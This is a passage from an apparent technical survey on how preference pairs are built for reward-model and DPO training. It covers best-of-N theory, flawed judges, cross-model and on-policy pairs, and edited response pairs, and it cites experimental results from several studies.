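The next step relies on a result from an earlier paper by the same researchers, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winner comes from a distribution p⁺ and the loser comes independently from a distribution p⁻. Two responses y and y′ can meet in two ways. Either y is the winner, with probability p⁺(y)p⁻(y′), or y′ is the winner, with probability p⁺(y′)p⁻(y). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that y won, and the logarithm of those odds splits into a term for each response:

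log odds = log[p⁺(y)/p⁻(y)] − log[p⁺(y′)/p⁻(y′)]

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log[p⁺(y)/p⁻(y)] as the reward. A reward model trained on enough of these pairs will learn that log ratio, up to a constant for each prompt.

To apply this to best-of-N, Pukdee and colleagues first study an idealized version in which the loser is a fresh random sample from the model and not one of the original N. The learned reward is then the logarithm of

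(F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N) / (F(y) − F⁻(y))

where the denominator is the ordinary probability of sampling y. The ratio is the average slope of the curve t^N between F⁻(y) and F(y). For N of at least 2, that curve gets steeper from left to right, so a better response always gets a higher reward. The reward model recovers the true ranking even though nobody ever observes the true reward.

A language model can write so many different responses that each one has a negligible probability. In that continuous case the ratio becomes the slope at a single point, N × F(y)^(N−1), and the reward simplifies to

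r(y) = (N − 1) log F(y) + constant

The margin between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is (N − 1) × log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 × (N − 1).

| N | Margin | Implied chance that the better response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% |
| 16 | 8.8 | over 99.9% |

The responses and the judge's assessments of them are the same in every row. Reward models trained with different values of N can therefore produce the same ranking of responses but very different margins.

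The margins also depend on which model wrote the candidates. If they came from a stronger model, the same two responses might fall at its 60th and 10th percentiles, and the margin at N = 4 would be 5.4 instead of 1.76. The margin depends on how many of the model's own responses fall between the two, and the formula doesn't include the true difference in quality.

Because of the logarithm, the reward separates bad responses much more than good ones. At N = 4, the margin between the 10th and 1st percentiles is 6.9, while the margin between the 99th and 90th is only 0.29, which makes the very best responses harder to pick out. If the loser is the worst of a separate batch of N, the reward becomes (N − 1) log[F/(1 − F)], and both margins are 7.2.

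### Pairs from a single batch

In practice, developers take the winner and loser from the same batch, so the loser never beats the winner. In the idealized version, the loser is a fresh sample, which beats the best of N with probability 1/(N + 1), or 33% at N = 2 and 6% at N = 16. The cases where the loser wins keep the learned margins finite. Without them, the reward model can always lower the training loss by widening every margin, so no finite reward minimizes the loss. The margins then depend on what the network can represent and, in practice, on when training stops.

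Pukdee and colleagues prove that the practical versions approach the idealized ones as N grows, if rewards have a fixed limit. For best against random, the average squared difference between the practical and idealized margins is at most a constant divided by N − 1. For best against worst, it is at most a constant times ρ^N, for some ρ below 1.

These results are asymptotic in N and guarantee little at the values of N that people use. For best against random, the constant in the bound grows very quickly with the largest reward margin allowed. If that margin is 8.8, the bound at N = 16 is larger than any difference that could occur. For best against worst, the ρ in the proof is at least one minus the probability of sampling the single best response. If that probability is one in 10,000, which is high for a long answer, ρ^16 is still at least 0.998.

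### Margin and connectivity

Wide margins make a ranking easier to learn, because an error in the estimated rewards reverses a pair only if it is larger than the margin. On this count a larger N is better. The cost is that the comparisons become less varied, which Pukdee and colleagues measure with a quantity called connectivity. Take any two reward functions that the network could represent, and let d be the difference between the margins they assign to a pair. Then

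connectivity = the smallest possible value of (average d² on training pairs) / (average d² on test pairs)

If connectivity is close to zero, two reward functions can look almost the same on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs, so the training data can't show which one is right.

A dataset can be drawn as a graph, with responses as dots and a line between any two that it compares. As N grows, the idealized best-against-random dataset becomes a star, with lines from the best response to all the others, while the best-against-worst dataset shrinks towards a single line. In the paper's lower bound on accuracy, the penalty for limited data is proportional to 1/(N² × connectivity), so a larger N reduces the penalty by widening the margins but raises it by lowering connectivity.

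The star is much better connected than the single line. If each test pair is two random samples from the same model, the average d² on the test pairs is twice the variance, across the model's responses, of the difference between the two reward functions. On the star's pairs, the average d² is at least that variance, because the loser is still an independent random sample. Connectivity is therefore at least one half for any N.

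Pairing the best response with the worst has no such lower bound. Two reward functions might differ by one point for every response in the middle half of the distribution and agree everywhere else. Half of all random pairs would reveal the difference, but only about 2% of best-against-worst training pairs would at N = 16, so connectivity is at most 0.04.

### Choosing N

The paper's first design rule is to use a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N when labels are plentiful and generating responses is the main expense. Pukdee and colleagues tested this rule on synthetic data with 16 possible responses, using the idealized version of best against random. With few training pairs, larger values of N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 was at least as accurate as the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8.

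They attribute the reversal to lost connectivity. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the test pairs were uniformly random, and in that case connectivity can't fall much below one half. Another likely cause is that a larger N produces more lopsided comparisons, which soon stop contributing to training. The paper's bound includes this effect in a constant that grows with the permitted margins, not in the connectivity term.

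The experiment on real text used prompts from UltraFeedback, responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a Skywork reward model as the judge. Larger N again helped when there were few pairs. With more pairs, smaller N caught up but this time did not overtake larger N. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. Pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one on small datasets, and about as well on large ones.

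Whether N = 16 saves labels in that comparison depends on whether a label means one best-of-N choice or one pairwise comparison. The paper treats choosing the best of N as easy and states that a tournament can do it in about log₂ N comparisons. However, log₂ N is the number of rounds, and finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons.

| | 2,048 pairs, N = 16 | 8,192 pairs, N = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 32,768 | 16,384 |
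| Pairwise comparisons by the judge | 30,720 | 8,192 |

At equal accuracy, N = 2 takes fewer resources on both counts. A tournament also produces 15 labelled pairs, but best-of-N construction usually keeps only one pair per prompt. The rule makes more sense when a judge can pick the best of many at a glance, as with images, one of the paper's examples.

### Choosing the candidates

The second design rule is that the model writing the candidates should produce many that fall between the responses developers most need to tell apart, because the margin between two responses grows with the share of candidates between them. For a safety reward model, these in-between candidates are mediocre answers, which are better than harmful ones and worse than good ones.

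To test this, Pukdee and colleagues made responses in a chosen percentile band more or less common, then trained on 512 best-against-random pairs with N = 4. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, adding responses around the 15th percentile improved accuracy most clearly, and adding them around the 85th reduced it substantially. On UltraFeedback, which covers general requests, making responses around the 30th, 50th or 85th percentile more common lowered accuracy, and making them less common raised it.

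On GSM8K, the rule had suggested including many nearly correct solutions, but accuracy improved when the researchers removed responses from the middle of the distribution. They explain that the model was already strong. Its typical response scored about 25, as high as the correct answers in the test, while the wrong answers averaged about 15. Few candidates scored between the two, and more high-scoring ones wouldn't have helped. This explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the result. It also shows that a developer has to know where the important test pairs fall in the model's own distribution before applying the rule.

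### When the judge is flawed

All of this theory assumes that the judge always picks the best response. In practice, the judge is often another reward model, and the results depend on the kind of mistakes it makes.

If the judge's mistakes are random and independent, the theory mostly holds. A better response is still more likely to win, so the idealized version still recovers the true ranking, with smaller margins. Systematic mistakes, such as a preference for length, give the judge a consistent ranking of its own. Every formula above then applies with the judge's score in place of true quality, so the new reward model learns the judge's ranking.

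Checking the labels may not reveal this. Suppose a judge's scores and true quality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.7. The judge orders about 75% of random pairs correctly, but the response it scores highest out of 64 is better than the one it scores lowest more than 99% of the time. A reward model that learned the judge's ranking perfectly from these nearly flawless labels would still get about a quarter of random pairs wrong.

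Pace, Mallinson and colleagues used a judge of roughly this quality in *West-of-N* (2024), an early study of best-against-worst pairs for reward models. They trained the judge on half of the human comparisons in the Reddit summarization data, and it agreed with the human label on 72.5% of test pairs. They then sampled 64 summaries per post, used the judge to pick the best and worst, and trained a new reward model on an equal mix of these pairs and human-labelled ones. They also tried other ways of choosing the extra pairs. The win rate in the table is how often a separate preference model favoured the new reward model's top choice out of 64 summaries over an ordinary sample.

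| Extra pairs, labelled by the judge | Accuracy on human-labelled pairs | Win rate of top choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random samples | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Training on pairs of two random samples slightly hurt the reward model, presumably because the judge mislabelled so many of them. Pairing the best sample with the worst improved both accuracy and win rate. Pairing the best with a random sample lowered accuracy but raised the win rate, perhaps because every pair includes a top response, and choosing from 64 responses requires recognizing the top ones.

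Pace and colleagues show that if the judge's estimated preference probability is within ε of the truth for every possible pair, then as N grows, the label on the best-against-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, that is at least 80%. Requiring this accuracy on every pair is demanding. A judge that is accurate on average may still be badly wrong about the responses it selects, because a search through many responses tends to find the ones the judge overrates most.

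The researchers looked for this problem and saw no sign of it up to N = 64. According to GPT-4, the labels became more accurate as N increased. But the calculation above shows that labels on extreme pairs can be accurate even when the ranking is flawed. The new reward model's accuracy on human-labelled pairs was 72.5%, the same as the judge's, as you would expect if it had mainly learned to copy the judge.

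Keeping only the pairs on which the judge was most confident improved results further, but Stiennon and colleagues had found the opposite for human labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that a person's uncertain label still reflects human preferences better than a model's guess.

Some of the other experiments can't detect a flawed judge. In the UltraFeedback experiment on choosing N, the Skywork model labelled both the training and test pairs, so accuracy measured how well the new reward model imitated Skywork. On GSM8K, Pukdee and colleagues found that the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily. They kept only test pairs where the correct answer scored at least two points higher, which removed the pairs the judge got wrong.

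*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) compared two rules for selecting DPO pairs. For each prompt, the researchers sampled six responses from the policy before training and used ArmoRM, a public reward model, to label either the best and worst of the six or a random two. By the earlier arithmetic, the average gap is 71 percentile points for the best and worst of six and 33 for a random pair. The table gives the average ArmoRM score on held-out prompts.

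| Policy and prompts | Before training | DPO on best against worst | DPO on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 0.1519 | 0.1761 | 0.1804 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 0.1598 | 0.1820 | 0.1810 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 0.1293 | 0.1491 | 0.1485 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 0.1349 | 0.1484 | 0.1458 |

In the two middle rows, the rules differ by less than 5% of the improvement from training. In the other two, each rule does better once, by roughly a fifth. Matrenok and colleagues also found that ArmoRM still has some bias towards length on unfamiliar responses. After they corrected the scores for length, random pairs did better in both Magpie-Air rows and worse in both UltraFeedback rows. They couldn't repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

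The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In one, ArmoRM both labelled the training pairs and scored the final policies, so no label was wrong by the test's standard. Each dataset also had at least 61,000 prompts. In the UltraFeedback experiment on choosing N, the judge's preferences were likewise the standard, and the selection rule made little difference once there were many pairs. In *West-of-N*, human labels were the standard, the judge was often wrong about random pairs, and pairing the best response with the worst helped. So with plenty of data, this pairing probably helps mainly because the labels are more often right, and the wider margin matters less.

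## What changes when the two responses come from different models?

Two responses from a single model are both things that model tends to write, however the developer samples them. Taking them from different models widens the range of quality and style, and many public datasets do this. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of preference data for safety training, mentions UltraFeedback, which samples four of 17 models for each prompt, and a dataset from Intel that always ranks GPT-4's answer above one from LLaMA-13B.

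The labels in Intel's dataset cost nothing because nobody compares the answers. By contrast, using GPT-4o to score responses for Tülu 3, an open language model, cost about $10,000. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) replaced those scores with a rule that the larger of two models gives the better answer. GPT-4o agreed with the rule on 80.5% of pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

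### Learning who wrote the answer

Suppose people prefer a large model's answers to a small model's 90% of the time, and the large model always uses bullet points while the small one never does. A reward model that only checks for bullet points then scores 90% on these pairs. It gives all the large model's answers the same score, so on pairs of those it does no better than a coin toss. Compare it with a reward model that ignores layout and judges the content imperfectly (all the figures are made up):

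| Test pairs | Checks for bullet points | Judges content |
|---|---|---|
| Large model against small model | 90% | 85% |
| Two answers from the large model | 50% | 70% |

Testing on new prompts doesn't expose the problem, because the same two models answer them in the same two styles. The bullet-point rule scores five points higher on that test, but it would choose at random in best-of-N sampling from the large model.

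Training does little to move the reward model beyond the rule. Once it predicts a 90% chance that the large model wins, each pair that follows the rule produces a gradient of only 0.1 on the score difference. To improve further, the reward model has to learn from the remaining 10% of pairs what makes a plain answer better.

The problem is worse when the source alone decides the label. As with best-of-N pairs, the reward model then learns the log ratio of the winners' distribution to the losers':

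r(y) = log[p_large(y) / p_small(y)] + constant

This is also the best possible statistic for guessing which of the two models wrote y. A perfectly trained reward model would therefore detect authorship, and it would reward good answers only to the extent that their quality indicates the large model wrote them.

Suppose the large model uses bullet points in 95% of its answers and is correct in 70%, while the small model uses them in 5% and is correct in 50%, and the two traits are independent within each model. Bullet points then add 5.9 points of reward and correctness adds 0.8, so a wrong answer with bullet points scores about 5 points higher than a correct one without them.

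Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive the same ratio for DPO. At the optimum, DPO multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by this ratio raised to the power 1/β. They note that β is often between 0.03 and 0.1, which makes the exponent between 10 and 33, so a small difference in style between two models can become a large one in the policy.

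### Safety training with other models' answers

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested how much the source of the pairs matters for safety. They took six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, gave each one supervised training on general and safety data, and then trained it with DPO on 10,000 safety prompts. Only the construction of the pairs varied. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies for harm from 1 to 5. An attack succeeded if the reply got a 5. These are the average success rates across the six models:

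| Winner | Loser | What decides the label | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response that people chose in the original dataset | Model's own response | Source | 57% |
| A larger model's response | Model's own response | Source | 55% |
| GPT-4o's response | Model's own response | Source | 54% |
| Best response from six similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | Reward model | 28% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | | People | 26% |
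| Best response from eleven models | Worst from the same pool | Reward model | 22% |
| Best of the model's own responses | Worst of its own responses | Reward model | 14% |

The model's own responses gave the lowest rate for all six models. When the researchers used general prompts instead, the choice of pairs changed a model's average score on five standard benchmarks by at most 2 points. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes varied more. For example, Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored from 38% to 50% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, depending on the pairs.

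To explain the safety results, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell winners from losers. When GPT-4o's answers were the winners, the classifier separated them from the losers almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell nearly to zero within a few steps. With the model's own responses, the two groups overlapped and the loss fell slowly. Attack success was lowest when winners and losers were moderately easy to separate. The researchers concluded that very separable pairs let the model learn superficial cues, while inseparable pairs may have weak or contradictory labels.

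They couldn't find the cue. For one model, attack success had been 51%. It was 49% after they matched the average lengths of winners and losers, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test requests, none of these differences is clearly more than chance.

Wrong labels may explain much of the result. When labels were assigned by source, nobody checked which response was safer. These models had already had some safety training, so a model's refusal could be labelled worse than an external answer that complied, and the pair would teach the model not to refuse. If we compare only the rows where a reward model chose the winner, using other models' responses raises attack success by 8 to 14 points, not 40. The researchers describe a variant in which a reward model chooses between the external response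 and the model's own. That variant would help isolate the effect of labelling, but their full results table doesn't include it.

The smaller difference also depends on how you count successful attacks. The researchers reported a second measure, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains no stock refusal phrase. By that measure, attacks succeeded 36% of the time after training on the eleven-model pool and 54% after training on the model's own responses, the reverse of the order under GPT-4o's ratings. GPT-4o's ratings are probably more reliable, since a reply can be harmless without a stock phrase. The pairs labelled by source had the worst averages on both measures.

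### Two weak answers can improve a stronger model

Geng and colleagues also labelled pairs by source, but their results were much better. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training, and trained it with DPO to prefer one small model's responses to those of an even smaller one. They averaged scores over 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, maths, reasoning, coding and following instructions.

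| Training pairs | Winning model's score | Losing model's score | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original pairs | | | 63.0 |

The original pairs used responses from much larger models and labels from GPT-4o. Pairs from two small Qwen models worked just as well. Pairs were useful even when the winning response came from Qwen 1.5B, which scored 11.4 points lower than Tülu. Supervised training on the winning responses alone improved Tülu only when they came from a stronger model, so with weak models the benefit came from comparing the winning response with the losing one.

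A simpler experiment shows what DPO does with such pairs. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After the researchers trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, it averaged 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. When they reversed the preference, it averaged 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it averaged 6.1. The model had learned whether to use more or fewer headings, but not how many to use.

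Geng and colleagues prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier that divides its inputs with a flat boundary. A student learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a worse teacher. Let α be the cosine of the angle between a classifier and the correct one, so that α = 1 means perfect accuracy, with subscripts 0, c and r for the student, the chosen teacher and the rejected teacher. The average training step moves the student along the difference between the two teachers. This improves the student if

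(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0 × overlap

The overlap measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors aligns with the student's errors. If the teachers' errors are random and there are many input features, the overlap is close to zero. For example, suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

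In the same example, if the teachers' errors are unrelated to each other, a correlation of only about 0.16 between their difference and the student's errors would cancel the benefit. Real language models learn from similar data and share many tendencies, so their errors are unlikely to be random.

### How both results can hold

In both studies, DPO moved the model toward whatever distinguished the preferred responses from the rejected ones. The larger model was better on most of Geng and colleagues' benchmarks, so this was the right direction. It was sometimes the wrong direction for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Qwen 3B resisted 57.6% of them, while Qwen 1.5B resisted 71.1%. After Tülu learned to prefer the 3B model's responses, its resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%, even though its general score rose by 6.2 points. It still refused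 plainly unsafe requests as often as before.

This explanation is incomplete. Llama 3B resisted jailbreaks better than Llama 1B, yet training Tülu on that pair also lowered its resistance, to 82.0%. Training on Tülu 3's original pairs instead lowered it to 79.1%. The researchers suspect the drops came from the prompts, which are the same in all these datasets and may not have brought out useful differences in safety.

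The two studies also built their pairs differently. Wang, Chen and colleagues' source-labelled pairs always labelled the model's own response as the rejected one, so every pair pushed the model away from its current behaviour, including any refusals. In Geng and colleagues' main experiments, both responses came from other models of the same family, so they probably differed less in style than a GPT-4o answer and a small model's answer.

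Neither study trained a separate reward model on pairs labelled by which model wrote each response. A reward model trained to prefer Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's might distinguish those two models very well, but we still wouldn't know how well it ranked Tülu's responses.

### How good does the winner have to be?

Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5, and Tülu improved more as the average gap between preferred and rejected responses grew, up to a gap of about 0.55. Better preferred responses helped only until they were about as good as Tülu's own. Training Tülu to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 32B or 14B model made it worse. The researchers suggest that DPO was lowering the probability of both responses, which does more harm when both are better than what Tülu would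 write.

Pan and colleagues started from the same Tülu model and concluded that the winner's quality matters most. They used a reward model's scores to sort the responses to each prompt into five quality levels. They measured results on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies to 805 requests with GPT-4's replies, and the score is corrected for length. When the best response was the winner, changing the loser's level moved the score only between 33.6% and 36.5%. When the worst response was the loser, improving the winner raised the score from 25.8% to 36.5%.

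That range also includes a wider gap, so they tried to separate the gap's effect from that of response quality. When they kept the same winners and nearly halved the gap by choosing better losers, the result fell only from 33.0% to 31.6%. When they improved both responses and kept the gap about the same, the result rose by 7 to 9 points.

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of benchmark. Improving the winner in Pan and colleagues' experiment added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only about 1 point each on school maths and instruction following. An average over 11 benchmarks would show a much smaller effect. A strong winner helps but isn't necessary, since Geng and colleagues' best weak pairs reached 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2, almost the same as Pan and colleagues' best winners.

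### Response quality against distance from the policy

If good winners help, a small model might learn more from a better model's answers than from its own. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, tested this by taking both responses in each pair from the same model, either the policy or the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B. They sampled five responses per prompt and used the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best and worst. Because the same model wrote both responses, authorship couldn't predict the label, so the shortcut described above can't explain the results.

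Qwen's pairs worked clearly better than the policy's own for Mistral-Base, a version of Mistral-7B with only supervised training. The policy's own pairs worked better for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already been trained much more. Wang, Li and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Qwen's responses are better but further from what the policy would write, which makes training less stable. They argue that this distance matters less for a model that has had little post-training.

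They measure closeness to the policy π as

closeness = exp(average over tokens of log[π(token) / Σ π(v)²])

The sum runs over every possible next token v and equals the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. The policy's own responses therefore score about 1, and responses made of tokens that are unlikely under the policy score lower.

They also tried a compromise called InCo-DPO, in which Qwen writes the first two to eight tokens of each response and the policy writes the rest at a slightly lower temperature. In this table, reward is the average ArmoRM score of the responses, and the win rate is from AlpacaEval 2.

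| Policy | Who wrote the responses | Reward | Closeness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.60 | 46.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Policy | 0.144 | 1.01 | 48.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Qwen, then policy | 0.146 | 0.89 | 50.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen | 0.151 | 0.54 | 65.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Policy | 0.147 | 0.91 | 68.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Qwen, then policy | 0.150 | 0.90 | 71.9% |

A few words from Qwen were enough to raise the reward while keeping the responses close to the policy. The researchers also asked Gemma to rewrite Qwen's full answers in its own style. The rewritten answers had a reward of 0.151 but a closeness of 0.68, and training on them gave 68.4%, no better than training on Gemma's own samples. The rewritten and continued responses had nearly the same reward, so comparing them gives the best evidence that distance from the policy matters.

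The evidence for Llama is weaker. Its own samples scored only 1.2 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, so the two sources were practically tied. The choice of external model can also matter more than whether the data is on-policy. For Gemma, pairs from Athene-70B gave 57.2%, 8.6 points lower than pairs from Qwen.

### Testing the explanation

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found a similar split and showed that it can change during training. They compared DPO on the policy's own responses with DPO on UltraFeedback's responses from many models, using the same preference model to label both. They then repeated the comparison, starting from the newly trained models. One of their policies, Zephyr, is another version of Mistral-7B that has had only supervised training.

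They also used the preference model to compare the policy's responses directly with UltraFeedback's. The second column below shows the share of comparisons the policy won, and the others show the change in AlpacaEval 2 win rate in points.

| Starting policy | Policy's share of wins | Training on UltraFeedback pairs | Training on its own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
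| Zephyr | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr, after UltraFeedback pairs | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr, after its own pairs | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Phi-2, a 2.7B model | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Sun and colleagues propose training on whichever source wins more of these comparisons. Across five policies, each at three points in training, this rule identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after training on its own pairs. In four of the successful cases, the two sources differed by less than a point.

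These results suggest that response quality matters, but in another of their experiments the benefit of better responses depended on the stage of training. They trained Zephyr on pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's responses but less varied. At the start, these pairs added only 5.4 points, less than half of what UltraFeedback added and about the same as Zephyr's own pairs. After a round of UltraFeedback training, they added 8.6 points, more than another round of UltraFeedback but less than Zephyr's own pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a weak policy needs variety first and quality later. Varied responses probably also differ more in quality, so the early benefit of variety might come from wider quality gaps.

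Which source of pairs works better may also depend on the type of task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses or on the same number of pairs from UltraFeedback, using the same loss. Overall scores on AlpacaEval 2 were almost equal, at 27.3% and 27.9%. The model's own pairs gave better results on maths and coding requests, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, and worse results on creative writing and personal recommendations, by 2.9 and 3.3 points. These differences are uncertain because each category contains only part of the 805 requests. A half-and-half mixture scored 29.4% overall, higher than either source alone. The mixture helped Tülu-3-8B-SFT more, scoring 20.6%, compared with 15.2% for its own pairs and 14.2% for UltraFeedback's.

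A pair can also combine responses from different sources. *AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, took four responses from Tülu-3-8B-SFT and four from other models, and compared ways of pairing them while keeping the distribution of quality gaps the same. Pairing each response from another model with one of Tülu's gave the best results, 1.4 points better than pairing the other models' responses with each other and 2.6 points better than pairing Tülu's responses with each other.

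This looks like the construction that did badly in *More is Less*, but *AIR* chose the label by scoring the responses, so the policy's own response could win. Its benchmarks also measured general ability, not resistance to attacks. Together, the results suggest that comparing the policy with other models is safer when someone checks which response is better.

There is also a theoretical reason to keep collecting new on-policy pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses coverage, which is roughly how well the sampled responses represent what the ideal policy would write. With enough pairs in each round, every update brings the policy closer to the ideal one, so the next round has better coverage and a smaller error. The paper also proves that a learner that uses only samples from the starting model can have an exponentially larger overhead.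 These results favour new samples over samples from the starting model, but they don't show that new samples are better than those from a stronger model, which might cover good responses better from the start.

Quality and distance both seem to matter, but variety and the type of task also change which source works best. These experiments train the policy directly. The reason to use on-policy pairs is different for a separate reward model, which will have to score the policy's outputs.

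### Testing reward models on pairs from 14 models

Cross-model pairs are also common in benchmarks. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) is a test of over 18,000 pairs from about 3,200 real user prompts, which cover 37 scenarios about being helpful and 12 about avoiding harm. The responses come from 14 language models, chosen from the top to the bottom of public leaderboards to provide variety.

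GPT-4 Turbo listed five key features of a good response to each prompt, then scored every response on a five-point scale for how well it satisfied them. Responses to the same prompt could be paired if their scores differed by less than 2.5, which excluded the easiest comparisons. The researchers balanced the sizes of the score gaps and prioritized pairs whose responses came from different models. When people judged a sample of 200 pairs, they agreed with GPT-4 on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs.

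This design is good for testing whether a reward model works across many tasks and writing styles. On RMB's helpfulness pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 83.8%, but GPT-4o did better on harmlessness pairs, with 81.4% to Claude's 76.4%. RMB also has a harder test in which the judge must prefer one response to every worse response in a list. On harmlessness, GPT-4o passed 68.2% of these lists and Claude passed 51.8%, a gap of about 16 points, compared with 5 on pairs.

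RMB is less suitable for testing how well a reward model ranks many responses from one policy, because few of its pairs are likely to resemble that task. It also has too few pairs for studying particular combinations of models. Fourteen models make 91 combinations, so if the pairs are spread evenly, each combination has about 200 pairs, or four per scenario.

The labels also limit what the test can show. Claude matched GPT-4's helpfulness labels more often than people did, so a higher score at the top of the ranking may reflect closer agreement with GPT-4's preferences rather than better judgement. GPT-4o, which came first overall, may have benefited from its similarity to GPT-4 Turbo.

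The limit on score gaps makes authorship a weaker clue but doesn't remove it, since stronger models will still win more often. Any benchmark of this kind could report the accuracy of a baseline that ignores the text and always picks the response from the model with the better record, the same shortcut that could inflate agreement in the MT-Bench study. If that baseline scores 75%, a reward model's 80% could come from evaluating the responses or mostly from recognizing which model wrote each one. Pairs from a single model would help separate these explanations, because both responses have the same author. Pairs with the same content in two different styles would also help.

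## What do edited responses reveal that sampled pairs do not?

Two sampled answers usually differ in many ways, and their label doesn't show which difference determined the preference. An edited pair differs only in the edit. If changing "six minutes" to "sixteen minutes" in the answer about boiling eggs doesn't lower the reward model's score, we know the model failed to penalize the wrong cooking time.

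Holding the text fixed also changes what a reward model learns. A typical reward model computes its score as w · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of features that the network extracts from the prompt and response, and w is the list of weights in its final layer. Each training pair moves w in the direction

(1 − σ(gap)) × (φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻))

Any feature with the same value in both responses cancels. If the winner is more accurate and longer, this step raises the weights on both accuracy and length, even if length had nothing to do with the label. If an editor only corrected a mistake and the length didn't change, the weight on length stays the same. Real networks are messier, because their features rarely match ideas like accuracy neatly and training changes the features too.

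The drawback of edited responses is that an editor chose the change, so they may test for a mistake the policy never makes. The policy may also make mistakes that no editor thought of.

### A length preference hidden by an average

For the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve existing summaries, some by human writers and some by a supervised model. A different labeller then compared the two versions without knowing which was the edit. These are the results for the 6.7B reward model:

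| Effect of the edit | Reward model prefers the edit | People prefer the edit | The two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter summary | 66.0% | 76.2% | 65.5% |
| Longer summary | 89.2% | 88.6% | 80.2% |
| All edits | 83.7% | 85.6% | 76.7% |

Overall, the reward model chose the improved version almost as often as people did, with a gap of 1.9 points. It matched people on edits that lengthened the summary but was 10 points behind on edits that shortened it. The averages imply that about 76% of the edits made the summary longer. If half had shortened it instead, the overall gap would have been 4.8 points.

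People also preferred longer edits more often than shorter ones, by 12 points. They may have been right to, since adding a missing fact probably helps more than trimming a phrase. The reward model's difference was 23 points. The extra 11 points suggest that it gives length more weight than people do, although it might also be worse at detecting what the shorter edits fixed.

The reward model's preference for longer summaries is much harder to see in sampled pairs. When both summaries came from the 1.3B supervised model, the reward model chose the longer one 54.3% of the time and labellers chose it 54.4% of the time. For the 6.7B supervised model, the figures were 60.3% and 56.9%.

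The agreement rates in the table are close to chance for longer edits and above it for shorter ones. If the reward model and the reader preferred edits at the rates shown but independently of each other, they would agree on 80.3% of the longer edits and 58.4% of the shorter ones. They actually agreed on 80.2% and 65.5%. Knowing that the reader disliked a longer edit therefore tells you almost nothing about whether the reward model disliked it too. We would expect this if nearly every longer edit was an improvement and the two judges made unrelated mistakes. They rejected the same shorter edits more often than chance would predict, perhaps because some cuts removed something useful. This comparison is approximate because the agreement rates leave out cases where the reader was uncertain.

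### Artificial changes

Stiennon and colleagues also used rules to build pairs in which one summary was better by design. The table shows how often two reward models scored the better summary higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B | 6.7B |
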